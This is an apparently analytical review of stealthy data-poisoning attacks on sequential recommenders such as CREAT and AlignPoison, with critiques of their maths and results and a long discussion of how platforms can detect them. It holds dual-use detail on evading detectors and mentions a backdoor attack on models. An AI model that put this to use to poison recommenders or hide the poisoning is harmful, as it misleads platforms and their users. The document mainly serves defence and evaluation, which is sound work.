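With $a = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the two versions give very different answers for a very strange item:

| Cost per unit of mass | Everything must move | Mass can appear and disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

CREAT uses a further extension that Tran, Janati and colleagues (2022), in *Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport*, developed for comparing two tables of data. It looks for two transport plans at once, one matching the rows of the tables and one matching the columns. In CREAT, the rows stand for whole histories and the columns for short runs of consecutive items. Each entry $\xi(h, p_k)$ records how a run $p_k$ relates to the whole history $h$, for instance through the dot product of their embeddings. With primes marking the altered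 history, the shift is

$$\min_{\pi^s,\,\pi^f}\ \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big|\xi(h_i, p_k) - \xi'(h'_j, p'_l)\big|^p\, \pi^s_{ij}\,\pi^f_{kl} \;+\; \sum_{m=1}^{2} \lambda_m\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^s_{\#m}\otimes\pi^f_{\#m}\,\big\|\,\mu^s_m\otimes\mu^f_m\big)$$

The first sum penalizes moving mass, and the second penalizes mass that the two plans, $\pi^s$ and $\pi^f$, create or destroy relative to the original weights $\mu$. The solver holds one plan fixed while it improves the other, then switches. Su and colleagues describe one vector per history, so the plan for whole histories has only one possible pairing. In effect, the measure compares how well each short run fits the history before and after the change.

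### What the measure misses

Tran and colleagues designed their unbalanced method to ignore outliers. They prove that outliers can add only a limited amount to its cost but can raise the balanced version's cost without limit. In their demonstration, as they overwrote one row of a 20-by-15 table with larger and larger values, the balanced cost climbed steeply and the unbalanced cost stayed stable.

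This property is useful for comparing noisy datasets, but it weakens a stealth constraint. In the ten-purchase example, an item 25 times as costly to reach adds only 0.03 to the measured shift. An attacker who has already accepted a strange replacement therefore has little reason to avoid an even stranger one. How soon this happens depends on the penalty weights, which Su and colleagues don't report.

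The measure also compares each altered history only with its own original, so it does not capture how much the target product's overall popularity has risen. CREAT inserts the target into 10% of histories. On Beauty, this adds 2,236 interactions for one product, when the average product has about 17, even though each history may have changed only slightly.

Other attacks have used optimal transport on whole populations. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a 2021 attack by Doan and colleagues that hides a backdoor in a model, so that inputs with a certain trigger produce the attacker's chosen output. The attack uses a method related to optimal transport to keep the model's internal representations of triggered inputs close to those of clean ones. A similar comparison across all histories might have discouraged CREAT from using the target so often.

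On the film datasets, CREAT can leave an even simpler trace by putting the same film in a history twice. This happens when it makes both of the two replacements it is allowed. MovieLens stores one rating per user and film, so a clean history never contains a repeat.

### Attack first, stealth second

CREAT trains the masker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. In the first stage, the reward depends only on directionality and diversity, so the masker learns to attack but not to avoid detection. The second stage adds the measure of shift to the reward and adjusts the masker accordingly.

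In the second stage, the masker makes a group of 32 attempts and compares their rewards. Su and colleagues adapt this technique from the training of DeepSeek's language models. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4 have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the best attempt has an advantage of 1.45 and the worst has −0.80. The masker then becomes more likely to repeat the best attempt and less likely to repeat the worst.

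A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps training stable. The training objective divides the probability of a choice by its probability at the end of the first stage, and moving this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 brings no further improvement in the objective. If the band ran from 0.8 to 1.2, and the masker chose a position 30% of the time after the first stage, raising that above 36% would bring no further improvement. The second stage could then only modify the original attack, not replace it with a much stealthier one. But Su and colleagues also give an update rule without this limit, so it is unclear how strongly the limit applies.

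### How much weight should stealth get?

A fixed penalty on shift would be too weak for some histories and too strict for others. CREAT therefore recalculates the penalty's weight as it trains, using the method from *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent* (Gong, Liu and Liu, 2021). The method minimises a loss $f$ while keeping another quantity $g$ at or below a limit $c$.

An ordinary training step moves the parameters against the gradient $\nabla f$. Gong and colleagues look for the direction $v$ closest to $\nabla f$ that also keeps $g$ under control:

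$$\min_v\ \lVert \nabla f - v\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla g\cdot v \ \ge\ g - c$$

The parameters move opposite to $v$, so the condition forces $g$ down when it is above the limit and lets it rise only slowly when it is below. This lower bound is the "dynamic barrier" of the title, as *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out.

If $\nabla f$ already meets the condition, it needs no correction. Otherwise the smallest correction is along $\nabla g$, so $v = \nabla f + \delta\,\nabla g$, with $\delta$ just large enough to meet the condition exactly:

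$$\nabla g\cdot\nabla f + \delta\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 = g - c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = \left[\frac{g - c - \nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\right]_+$$

The subscript plus means that negative values become zero. *Sampling with Mollified Interaction Energy Descent* (2022) states the same condition for a limit of zero.

To apply this to CREAT, let $A$ be the total attack reward and $C$ the cost of the shift, with limit $\rho$. The attacker wants to maximise $A$, so $f = -A$ and $g = C$. The two minus signs in the middle term cancel:

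$$\delta = \left[\frac{C - \rho + \nabla C\cdot\nabla A}{\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2}\right]_+, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,(\nabla A - \delta\,\nabla C)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the masker's parameters and $\eta$ for the step size.

The attacker can also treat stealth as a consistency reward $R = -C$ that must stay above a floor $r = -\rho$. Substituting these gives

$$\delta = \left[\frac{r - R - \nabla R\cdot\nabla A}{\lVert\nabla R\rVert^2}\right]_+, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,(\nabla A + \delta\,\nabla R)$$

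Both versions describe the same rule. With a cost, the middle term has a plus sign and the update subtracts the gradient. With a reward, the middle term has a minus sign, the update adds the gradient, and the violation is the floor minus the reward.

Su and colleagues mix the reward and cost conventions. They define the consistency term as a reward, the negative of the transport cost, but require it to stay below a limit, as if it were a cost. Their appendix first derives the weight with a plus sign, which is right for a cost and follows from their starting objective, despite a sign error in the line just before it. A few lines later the weight has a minus sign, while the violation and the update still follow the cost convention. The minus sign is also in their algorithm and in the version they published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

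The wrong sign can turn the penalty off when the attacker most needs it to limit the shift. Suppose the shift is 0.5 over its limit, with $\nabla A = (2, 0)$ and $\nabla C = (1, 1)$, so a step along $\nabla A$ to strengthen the attack also increases the shift.

| Middle term, with stealth as a cost | Weight $\delta$ | Update direction | Effect on attack reward | Effect on shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
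| Plus | 1.25 | (0.75, −1.25) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Minus | 0 | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 |

The attack still improves with the plus sign, and the shift starts to fall. If the sign is minus, the formula does not account for the violation and the shift grows.

If stealth is still defined as a reward, there is a different problem. The printed update subtracts the gradient of that reward, so any weight above zero pushes the masker towards less consistent histories. The explanation beside the formula describes how the update would behave with a plus sign instead of a minus, which suggests a typo, and the attack's code may be correct.

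The effect of CREAT's limit also depends on whether the consistency score is a cost or a reward. CREAT sets the limit at the group's average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If that multiple is positive, an average attempt always passes when the score is a cost with an upper limit, but always fails when the score is a reward with a floor. In the reward case, the masker is under constant pressure to become stealthier.

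In either case, the limit rises with the shifts the attack produces. For attempts with shifts of 2, 3 and 4 and a multiple of 1, the limit is 4. If every shift becomes ten times as large, the limit rises to 40. The rule can discourage attempts that are unusually conspicuous for their group, but it doesn't cap the shift at any fixed level.

Su and colleagues also compared the adaptive weight with fixed weights from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the adaptive weight promoted the target most on ML-1M and Beauty. The comparison doesn't include the size of the shift, so it doesn't establish that the adaptive weight gives a better trade-off. A weight that often fell to zero would also produce a strong attack.

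### How strong is CREAT?

Su and colleagues retrained NARM and BERT4Rec on the altered data and averaged five runs. The table gives HR@10 for target items of medium popularity. "Popular" inserts the target along with popular items as filler, and SSLAttack is a poisoning attack that they adapted to change real histories.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Best other attack | CREAT | CREAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
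| ML-1M | NARM | 0.0174 | 0.1069 (SSLAttack) | 0.1428 | 34% |
| ML-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.0128 | 0.1065 (Popular) | 0.1492 | 40% |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.0033 | 0.0751 (SSLAttack) | 0.1504 | 100% |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.0000 | 0.0109 (SSLAttack) | 0.2601 | 24 times as high |
| ML-20M | NARM | 0.0215 | 0.2207 (Popular) | 0.3041 | 38% |
| ML-20M | BERT4Rec | 0.0046 | 0.2431 (Popular) | 0.2628 | 8% |

CREAT has the highest figure in every row, but its lead over the best alternative is below 20% in eight of the 36 comparisons, including all six for BERT4Rec on ML-20M. The paper's claim that the lead exceeds 20% on all metrics is therefore false. For BERT4Rec on ML-20M, CREAT puts the target in first place for 2.41% of users, and SimAlter does so for 2.35%. An attacker on that dataset could get almost the same result without the masker by adding the target with some popular films.

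CREAT's huge lead on Beauty needs a different kind of caution, because two of the attacks it beat scored surprisingly low. Inserting the target with random filler gave an HR@10 of 0.0001 on BERT4Rec, and using popular filler gave 0.0000. Each attack could change only one item per history. If these two had used that change to insert the target, they would have differed from CREAT only in which of about seven positions they chose. The target would have appeared in a tenth of all histories, whereas the average product appears in fewer than one in a thousand. It is hard to see why a retrained model would then recommend the target to almost nobody.

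Su and colleagues don't say how the simple attacks divided their budget, but much of it may have gone to filler items. In that case, CREAT's lead would come partly from inserting the target item more often rather than placing it better. A fair test would insert the target into the same histories at random positions.

CREAT is also much better than Replace and SimAlter at promoting unpopular items. On BERT4Rec, CREAT raised the HR@10 of unpopular targets from zero to 0.071 on ML-1M, 0.200 on Beauty and 0.150 on ML-20M, while the two older attacks left it at zero. On NARM, CREAT reached 0.045, 0.010 and 0.095 on the same datasets, and neither older attack exceeded 0.004. CREAT gives the model examples of the target itself, so it doesn't need items that resemble the target. The popularity comparison leaves out the other attacks that insert the target, so it doesn't show how much CREAT gains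 by choosing where to insert it.

For popular targets, the advantage can be small. On BERT4Rec with ML-1M, CREAT reached 0.523 and Replace reached 0.483.

### The measured price of stealth

To find out what each part contributes, Su and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time and repeated the attack. These are the HR@10 figures:

| Version | NARM, ML-1M | NARM, Beauty | BERT4Rec, ML-1M | BERT4Rec, Beauty |
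|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREAT | 0.0157 | 0.5633 | 0.0186 | 0.6885 |
| No shift penalty | 0.0271 | 0.6291 | 0.0212 | 0.7461 |
| No directionality | 0.0117 | 0.5105 | 0.0140 | 0.6307 |
| No diversity | 0.0143 | 0.5547 | 0.0151 | 0.6603 |
| Neither attack reward | 0.0025 | 0.5051 | 0.0053 | 0.5044 |

Dropping the shift penalty raised the target's exposure by about 73% for NARM on ML-1M, 12% for NARM on Beauty, 14% for BERT4Rec on ML-1M and 8% for BERT4Rec on Beauty. The order is different in absolute terms, since the 73% increase is only 1.1 percentage points and the 12% increase is 6.6 points.

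Su and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how predictable users are. Another possible reason is that the penalty can change little in a history with only seven available positions. That would fit the results for NARM, where the penalty reduces attack strength by a much larger proportion on ML-1M, but on BERT4Rec the two datasets differ by only six percentage points.

The attack rewards show a similar pattern. Without either reward, CREAT kept 90% of its HR@10 on Beauty with NARM and 73% with BERT4Rec, but only 16% and 28% on ML-1M. Most of the effect on Beauty therefore seems to come from inserting the target anywhere, which makes the near-zero results for the simple attacks on that dataset even more puzzling.

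However, the figures for full CREAT in this table don't match the main results, although they should describe the same attack. On ML-1M they are about one-ninth as high for NARM and one-eighth as high for BERT4Rec. On Beauty they are nearly four times as high for NARM and more than twice as high for BERT4Rec. For NARM on ML-1M, this table gives 0.0157, which is below the main table's 0.0174 for the clean model.

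A difference in scale can't explain this, because the figures go down on one dataset and up on the other. Different target items might, but Su and colleagues don't mention changing them. The percentages above still compare attacks within one table, so they may be a fair guide to how much strength an attack gives up for stealth in whatever setting the table represents. Applying them to the main results would be unsafe, for example to conclude that CREAT without its penalty would reach 0.247 on NARM with ML-1M.

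Su and colleagues report how much exposure the attacker loses with the penalty, but not how much the penalty reduces the distribution shift. They test stealth through plots of the histories, the recommender's accuracy and one defence. The lost exposure alone doesn't prove that the penalty made the histories less conspicuous, because a penalty term that was irrelevant or had the wrong sign could also interfere with the masker and weaken the attack.

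### A simpler way to look natural

Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make an attack on a fixed model look natural without transport plans or reinforcement learning. Their method extends the gradient-based append attack. For each candidate item $j$, it combines two scores:

$$S(j) = w_g\,\mathrm{sim}_g(j) + w_s\,\tilde s(j \mid t), \qquad w_g + w_s = 1$$

The first score measures how well the item matches the direction the gradient indicates. The second measures how strongly the item is associated with the target, for instance because people often buy the two together. With equal weights, an item that scores 0.9 on the gradient and 0.1 on association gets a combined score of 0.50, and one that scores 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.65.

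The attack favors items associated with the target, but its candidate pool includes the items with the best gradient scores regardless of association. It can therefore still choose an item without that association if the item's gradient score is good enough.

The association score also leaves out the user. An attacker using it to promote face cream to someone who buys games would favour a cleanser that people often buy with face cream. The cleanser looks natural next to the cream but not in a gaming history. CREAT's measure at least compares the altered history with the user's original one.

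The score needs data on which items occur together, which Zhang and colleagues take from historical logs. However, they assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's training data. Public reviews might provide a substitute, but relying on them would mean assuming less secrecy than the paper does at the start.

On BERT4Rec with ML-1M, the association score alone raised the attack's success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, while improving the surrogate model alone raised it by 2 points. Still, the association score doesn't seem to weaken the attack, whereas CREAT lost exposure in all four of its tests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues add as many as ten items to a history and don't retrain the model. With so many additions, a few less effective ones probably don't weaken the attack much.

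The abstract reports a better evasion rate, but the only evidence that the additions look more natural is a case study of one MovieLens user, who mostly watches films from the 1990s, and one target, the 1998 film *Montana*. Ten of the 11 entries that the new method adds are from the 1990s, compared with five for the older gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues rate the older attack's stealth as low because it adds *Montana* three times. Their own list contains *Montana* and two other films twice each, so it has eight different films, compared with nine in the older attack's list.

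## How detectable are these attacks in fact?

A platform can examine all its users' histories and how the model behaves after training on them, whereas attack papers usually argue that each altered history looks normal on its own. If someone were promoting a face cream to people who buy games, for example, the platform could look for signs of this in five places.

| What the platform examines | Possible sign of the attack |
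|---|---|
| A single history | A cosmetic product between two games, or the same product listed twice |
| An item's interaction count | A sudden rise in buyers of the face cream |
| Item-to-item transitions | The face cream keeps appearing straight after the same console |
| The model's internal representations | Some histories have vectors far from the rest |
| Overall accuracy | The model predicts users' next purchases less well |

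### What can one history show?

A detector is a rule that flags certain histories. If clean histories follow a distribution $P$ and altered ones a distribution $Q$, a rule that flags the set $A$ has a detection rate of $Q(A)$ and a false-positive rate of $P(A)$. No rule can make the gap between these rates larger than the total variation distance:

$$Q(A) - P(A)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_x \big|Q(x)-P(x)\big|$$

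The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose 60% of clean histories contain only games, 35% only cosmetics and 5% both, while the shares among altered histories are 57%, 33% and 10%. The total variation distance is 0.05. Flagging every mixed history catches 10% of the altered histories and 5% of the clean ones, and no other rule based on these categories gives a larger gap. If the platform can accept only a 1% false-positive rate, it can flag a random fifth of the mixed histories, which catches 2% of the altered histories.

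CREAT measures shift by transport cost, and a low transport cost doesn't guarantee a small total variation distance. Clean MovieLens histories never repeat a film, so a rule that flags repeats will catch every history where CREAT writes the target in twice, with no false positives, however low the transport cost.

The same rule would catch the polluted history in the one-user case study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which repeats three films. They rate its stealthiness as high, partly because the added films suit a user who prefers the 1990s. But this user's real history includes at least eight films from before 1990, two of them from 1949, so older additions would not have been especially odd. The rating is also their own judgement, with no detector behind it. (On a music service, where people replay songs, a rule against repeats would be useless.)

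To detect less obvious signs of an attack, the platform needs a model of what genuine histories look like. Shahrasb's *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* proposes learning this model from a part of the data that is less likely to be polluted. Older detectors rely on simpler features. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) uses one that looks for outliers in features such as the number of ratings, their average and their spread. Most sequential recommenders discard the rating values, so a detector working from the same data could not use some of these features.

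### Why small shifts add up

A platform can also ask whether a whole group of histories looks altered. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(Q/P)$ over altered histories. When records are independent, their divergences add, so for $n$ records

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n, Q^n)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

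If the divergence is 0.001 per history, the detection rate for one history can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.02. This limit rises to 0.17 for 60 suspect histories and 0.55 for 600. These history counts are close to real attack budgets on ML-1M, where Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack alters 60 histories and CREAT alters 604.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that detection is possible. Detection does improve if, for example, the platform gives every history a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the attack moves their average by 0.045 standard deviations. This shift also gives a divergence of 0.001.

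| Histories in the group | Upper limit on the gap | Best gap in this example | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.4% |
| 600 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.92 | 87% |

The last column is the chance of recognising a polluted group. It doesn't tell the platform which histories in a mixed group are altered.

The platform also has to choose the right group of histories to test. If it tests all 6,040 histories in ML-1M when only a tenth are altered, the average shift is a tenth as large and the divergence per history is about a hundredth as large. The upper limit is then 0.17, compared with 0.55 if it tests only the altered histories. None of the attack papers reports its divergence in this form, and real attacks may have values much larger or smaller than 0.001.

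### Counting interactions with one item

A natural group is everyone who has interacted with the same item. Su and colleagues don't test this grouping, but their dataset sizes and budgets allow a rough calculation. CREAT replaces items with the target in 10% of histories, once per history on Beauty and up to twice on the film datasets.

| Dataset | Average interactions per item | Most that CREAT can add for the target | Addition relative to the average |
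|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 292 | 1,208 | 4 times |
| ML-20M | 1,087 | 27,698 | 25 times |
| Beauty | 17 | 2,236 | 134 times |

On Beauty, an ordinary product would suddenly appear in a tenth of all histories. Once the platform suspected that product, it could flag every history that contained it. This would catch all 2,236 altered histories and only about 15 of the 20,127 others, a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%. Each altered history may look plausible on its own, since someone who buys shampoo might well buy face cream, but the attack is detectable because the same product was added to so many histories.

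The same approach works less well on ML-1M. It would flag all 604 altered histories, but also about 260 of the 5,436 unaltered ones, because the average film is already in nearly 5% of histories. A film with 1,500 ratings might not look unusual among the most popular films either. The platform would have to compare the film's count with its earlier count, which requires records from two dates.

A sudden rise in interactions doesn't prove an attack, because products sometimes become popular overnight. A platform that checks 12,101 items with a 1% false-positive rate will also flag about 121 of them by chance. It could use a much stricter threshold and still notice a product going from 17 interactions to more than 2,000, but it would need other evidence to tell whether the product was attacked or had become popular for another reason, such as appearing on television.

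### How could an attacker avoid this?

An attacker's simplest response is to alter fewer histories. If the platform investigated any product whose count more than doubled, an attacker promoting an average Beauty product could add it to only 17 histories without being investigated, less than 1% of CREAT's budget. On ML-1M, the same rule would allow 292 additions, about a quarter of the budget. Su and colleagues don't report results for smaller budgets, so we don't know how much less effective CREAT would be.

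Other experiments suggest that attacks could lose much of their effect when they change less data. In the playlist study by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, altering a tenth as many playlists cut the song's reach by nearly four-fifths. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on recommenders that generate item codes. Halving the share of fake histories from 1% to 0.5% reduced the target's gain in top-ten hit rate from 52.4 to 36.7 percentage points on industrial products and from 33.9 to 21.5 on office products, but hardly changed it on short videos (23.0 and 23.2). These gains apply only to users whose history ends with a particular popular item.

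Some attacks need very few fake accounts. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) describes SUI-Attack, which uses one fake account with up to 50 items. On a dataset of home-improvement products, it put the target item in the top 50 for 19.4% of users of one older recommender, compared with 26.2% when it used 50 accounts. On another recommender, the figures were 0.7% and 6.2%. None of the recommenders tested was sequential. But where such an attack works, the platform has only one fake account to find, and counts are almost no help in finding it.

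An attacker could also leave the target out of the altered histories and insert similar items instead, as Replace does. This spreads the extra interactions over many products, but it can make the attack much weaker. On BERT4Rec with Beauty, Replace failed to promote the moderately popular targets that CREAT promoted strongly. Adding decoys can also weaken the attack, because they use up part of the budget. If an attacker with CREAT's budget on Beauty promoted nine decoys as heavily as the target, the target would get about 224 additions, which is still 13 times the average product's total.

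Spreading the attack over time would make each week's rise smaller. But even over a year, 2,236 added interactions are 43 a week, for a product that would otherwise have 17 in the entire dataset. Choosing a popular target would probably hide the attack better, since a few hundred extra interactions may be within the product's normal variation, but sellers of popular products have less to gain.

### Has anyone counted item pairs?

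An attacker who keeps the target item's total number of appearances low can still leave an unusual pattern of transitions between items. AlignPoison's fake histories end with a popular item followed by the target, so the model learns to recommend the target after that item. Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that this doesn't overwhelm the data, because the popular items already appear many more times than the attack adds. Each popular item appears about 300 to 500 times in the short-video training data.

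The target, however, appears only one to five times. Suppose it appears three times and the popular item 400 times, and the attacker adds ten fake histories for this pair. The target then appears 13 times, ten of them right after the popular item. The training data has about 37,800 interactions, so if the order were random, the target would follow the popular item about 0.14 times on average.

A platform could look for such pairs, though it would also find genuine ones. A printer cartridge may appear mainly after one printer, and its count will jump when that printer goes on sale. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report no test based on item counts or transition counts, and neither do Su and colleagues for CREAT, so there are no measured detection rates for these methods. Counting pairs would probably work less well against CREAT, which puts the target in varied places, but the target's total count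 would still be high.

The closest published test concerns IndirectAD, the attack that promotes a target item together with an easier "trigger" item. Mao and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual item pairs. It was worse at separating fake users from real ones when the fake users made up 0.05% of users than when they made up 0.1%. Its performance was close to the baseline when the attack paired the two items less rigidly, which Mao and colleagues describe as a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability. The test ignores item order, as do the recommenders that IndirectAD attacks, so it doesn't show how well a platform could detect a repeated transition in a sequential recommender.

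### Plots and hidden representations

Su and colleagues' most direct evidence that CREAT's altered histories blend in comes from t-SNE, a technique that plots long vectors as points on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together. On their maps, CREAT's altered histories are mixed in with the originals, while those from two simpler attacks stand apart. On a similar map in the SUI-Attack paper, the fake users are scattered among the real ones.

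A map has no threshold for flagging a history, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. It can also hide real differences. Suppose each history's vector has 50 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts one entry by 2. The typical distance between a clean and an altered history is 10.2, compared with 10.0 between two clean ones, so a map based on distances could easily mix them. A detector that checks only the shifted entry would catch 37% of the altered histories at a 1% false-positive rate.

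AlignPoison provides a real example of the difference between a plot and a detector. Its authors drew t-SNE maps of 10,000 clean histories and 100 fake ones, using the recommender's hidden states, and found the fake ones well mixed with the clean ones. They then ran a Mahalanobis-distance detector on the same kind of data. For a history with hidden state $h$, the score is

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)$$

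where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of clean histories and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The score measures distance relative to that spread. If clean histories have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 2 units from the average has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake history gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AlignPoison's histories reached 0.64 on industrial products, 0.67 on office products and 0.71 on short videos. Fake histories filled with popular items, as in the bandwagon attack, reached 0.88 to 0.94. AlignPoison is therefore much harder to detect this way, but the detector still finds a difference that AlignPoison's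 developers thought the map hid.

Converting these values into detection rates requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 3% to 6% of AlignPoison's fake histories and 25% to 45% of the bandwagon attack's. Under the same assumption, averaging the scores of ten AlignPoison histories for the same target on the video dataset would raise the detection rate from 6% to about 56%, but the platform would first have to pick out those ten.

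In this test, Zhang, Duan and colleagues also give the model only the opening items and the popular item from each fake history, without the target that follows. The detector therefore cannot check the most suspicious step, from a very popular product to one that hardly anyone buys.

### Accuracy as an alarm

A platform might notice an attack because its recommendations get worse. Du and colleagues warn that a large drop in accuracy may reveal the attack, and INFAttack's own results include some large drops. On ML-1M, BERT4Rec's hit rate for users' true next items fell from 0.697 to 0.545, a loss of 22%. On LastFM, SASRec's hit rate fell from 0.298 to 0.234, a loss of 21%. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the losses range from about 6% to 22% and average 11%.

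As Du and colleagues emphasise, INFAttack usually does less damage than the attacks they compare it with, but an average loss of 11% is still large for a service that monitors its accuracy closely. Damage is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. For example, inserting the target along with random items reduced BERT4Rec's hit rate on ML-1M to 0.434, the largest loss for that model and dataset, but did little to promote the target.

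Other attacks cause much smaller losses. The poisoning attack DDSP reduced SASRec's accuracy by 2% to 5%, and Su and colleagues' charts show less damage from CREAT than from the attacks they compare it with. AlignPoison's results are too coarse to show whether its losses are also small. On office products, the hit rate rose from 0.13 to 0.15 with 0.5% fake histories and fell to 0.12 with 1%. On short videos, it fell from 0.06 to 0.04 with 0.5%, but because these figures are rounded to two decimals, the true loss could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. The test also excludes histories that end with one of the attack's popular items, and those are the histories for which the attack is meant to change the recommendations.

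A live platform may not see the losses that researchers measure. Du and colleagues test the model on items that users really chose, but on a platform, INFAttack's additions would be at the end of each history, where evaluations usually get their test items. The platform would then partly be testing whether the model predicts the attacker's additions, which an attacked model might do well. Comparing recommendations with users' later clicks would avoid this problem, unless the attacker was adding to those too.

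Even a clear drop in accuracy isn't proof of an attack, because a software fault or a change in what people are buying can have the same effect. The platform would still have to look for the altered histories.

### What happened when researchers ran detectors?

Published detection results are hard to compare because they use different measures. Accuracy is the least helpful of these when fake users are rare. If 5% of users are fake, a detector that flags nobody is 95% accurate, as *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) points out.

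A detector's false-positive rate matters as much as its detection rate. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) tested a detector that caught about 70% of fake users but also flagged about 12% of real ones. At those rates, a site with 10,000 real users and 500 fake ones would remove about 350 fake users and 1,200 real ones. After this filtering, an attack with fake users equal to 5% of the user base still raised the target's hit rate to 0.0067, about 2.7 times its original value. With only 0.5%, the hit rate stayed low because the detector removed many real users who had rated the target and left few fake ones.

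A low detection rate can also be misleading. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that the detector BaseDetect caught 92% of PoisonRec's fake profiles on a small film dataset, but only 34.5% of those from a newer attack built with AI agents. The reported precision and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 5% for PoisonRec and 58% for the newer attack, so against the newer attack the detector flagged a larger share of real users than of fake ones. If the figures are right, a platform could reverse the detector's decisions and catch 65.5% of the fake profiles with a false-positive rate of about 42%. That would be a poor detector, but it means the fake profiles are measurably different from real ones. The figures also imply that a third to a half of the test profiles were fake, far more than most attackers could manage.

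The SUI-Attack paper tests another detector on one dataset of car products and reports that SUI-Attack's fake users are harder for it to identify than those of other attacks. The paper tests the version with 50 fake accounts because it considers a single one too difficult to detect, so the result doesn't measure how detectable the single-account attack is.

AlignPoison reports one of the few results at a fixed false-positive rate. It uses Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), which *Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) proposed for finding fake accounts through the items they have in common. FAP starts with a few suspicious users and repeatedly spreads suspicion from them through a network that links each user to the items in their history. Users who share items with suspicious users are then rated more suspicious.

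In a simplified version, each item's score is the average of its users' scores, and each user's score is the average of their items' scores. Suppose one known fake account, with a score of 1, and three unknown accounts, with scores of 0, have bought the face cream. The cream gets a score of 0.25, and an unknown user who has bought the cream and a game with a score of 0 gets 0.125. If the fake account has also bought a console that 999 other users with scores of 0 own, the console gets only 0.001. A known fake account therefore raises other users' scores much more through rare items than through popular ones.

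Zhang, Duan and colleagues ran the detector FAP for 100 rounds, with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean users. It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake users, depending on the dataset, the budget and the form of the network. Flagging users at random would catch about 1%, and FAP did worse than that in ten of the 12 settings. The best result, 1.2%, probably corresponds to about two fake accounts.

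This shows that AlignPoison evades FAP as Zhang, Duan and colleagues used it, but their test was probably weak. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) found that FAP consistently performed worse than other fraud detectors. The five starting users may also have been the wrong ones. The team picked them by how active they were, how many items they had and how rare those items were, without knowing whether any of them was fake. If all five were real, FAP spread suspicion from innocent users. A platform that had already confirmed a few fake accounts could give FAP much better starting users.

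FAP also does not use most of what makes these fake histories unusual. In one version of the test, the network distinguished items in the history from the item to be predicted, but neither version recorded which item came immediately before the target.

A simple check of history length might have done better on the two product datasets. AlignPoison's fake histories contain at most four items, and the researchers had already removed every real user with fewer than five interactions. Flagging every complete history with fewer than five items would therefore have separated fake users from real ones perfectly. The check would work much less well on a real shopping site, where many genuine customers have bought only one or two things.

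## Are recommenders built on language models or item codes easier to poison?

The recommenders discussed so far give each item an arbitrary number and learn its embedding from users' histories. Newer systems also use the item's description or picture. Some turn this content into a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece. Others write out the user's history in words and use a language model to predict the next item. Both kinds still learn from users' histories, so fake histories can affect them. If a system reads product text, a dishonest seller can also try to manipulate it by altering that text.

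### Recommending by spelling out a code

*IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes item codes, called semantic IDs, and lists Google, Kuaishou and Meta among the companies that have used them in ranking systems. To build a code, the system first uses an encoder to turn the item's content into a vector. In a common method, it then finds the nearest entry in a codebook, records that entry's number, subtracts the entry from the vector and encodes the remainder with a second codebook.

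Suppose the first codebook has two entries, (1, 0) for gaming and (0, 1) for cosmetics. A face cream at (0.1, 0.8) gets the cosmetics entry, and subtracting that entry leaves (0.1, −0.2). A lipstick at (0.2, 1.1) also gets the cosmetics entry, which leaves (0.2, 0.1). The two products share the first part, or token, of their codes and differ in the second.

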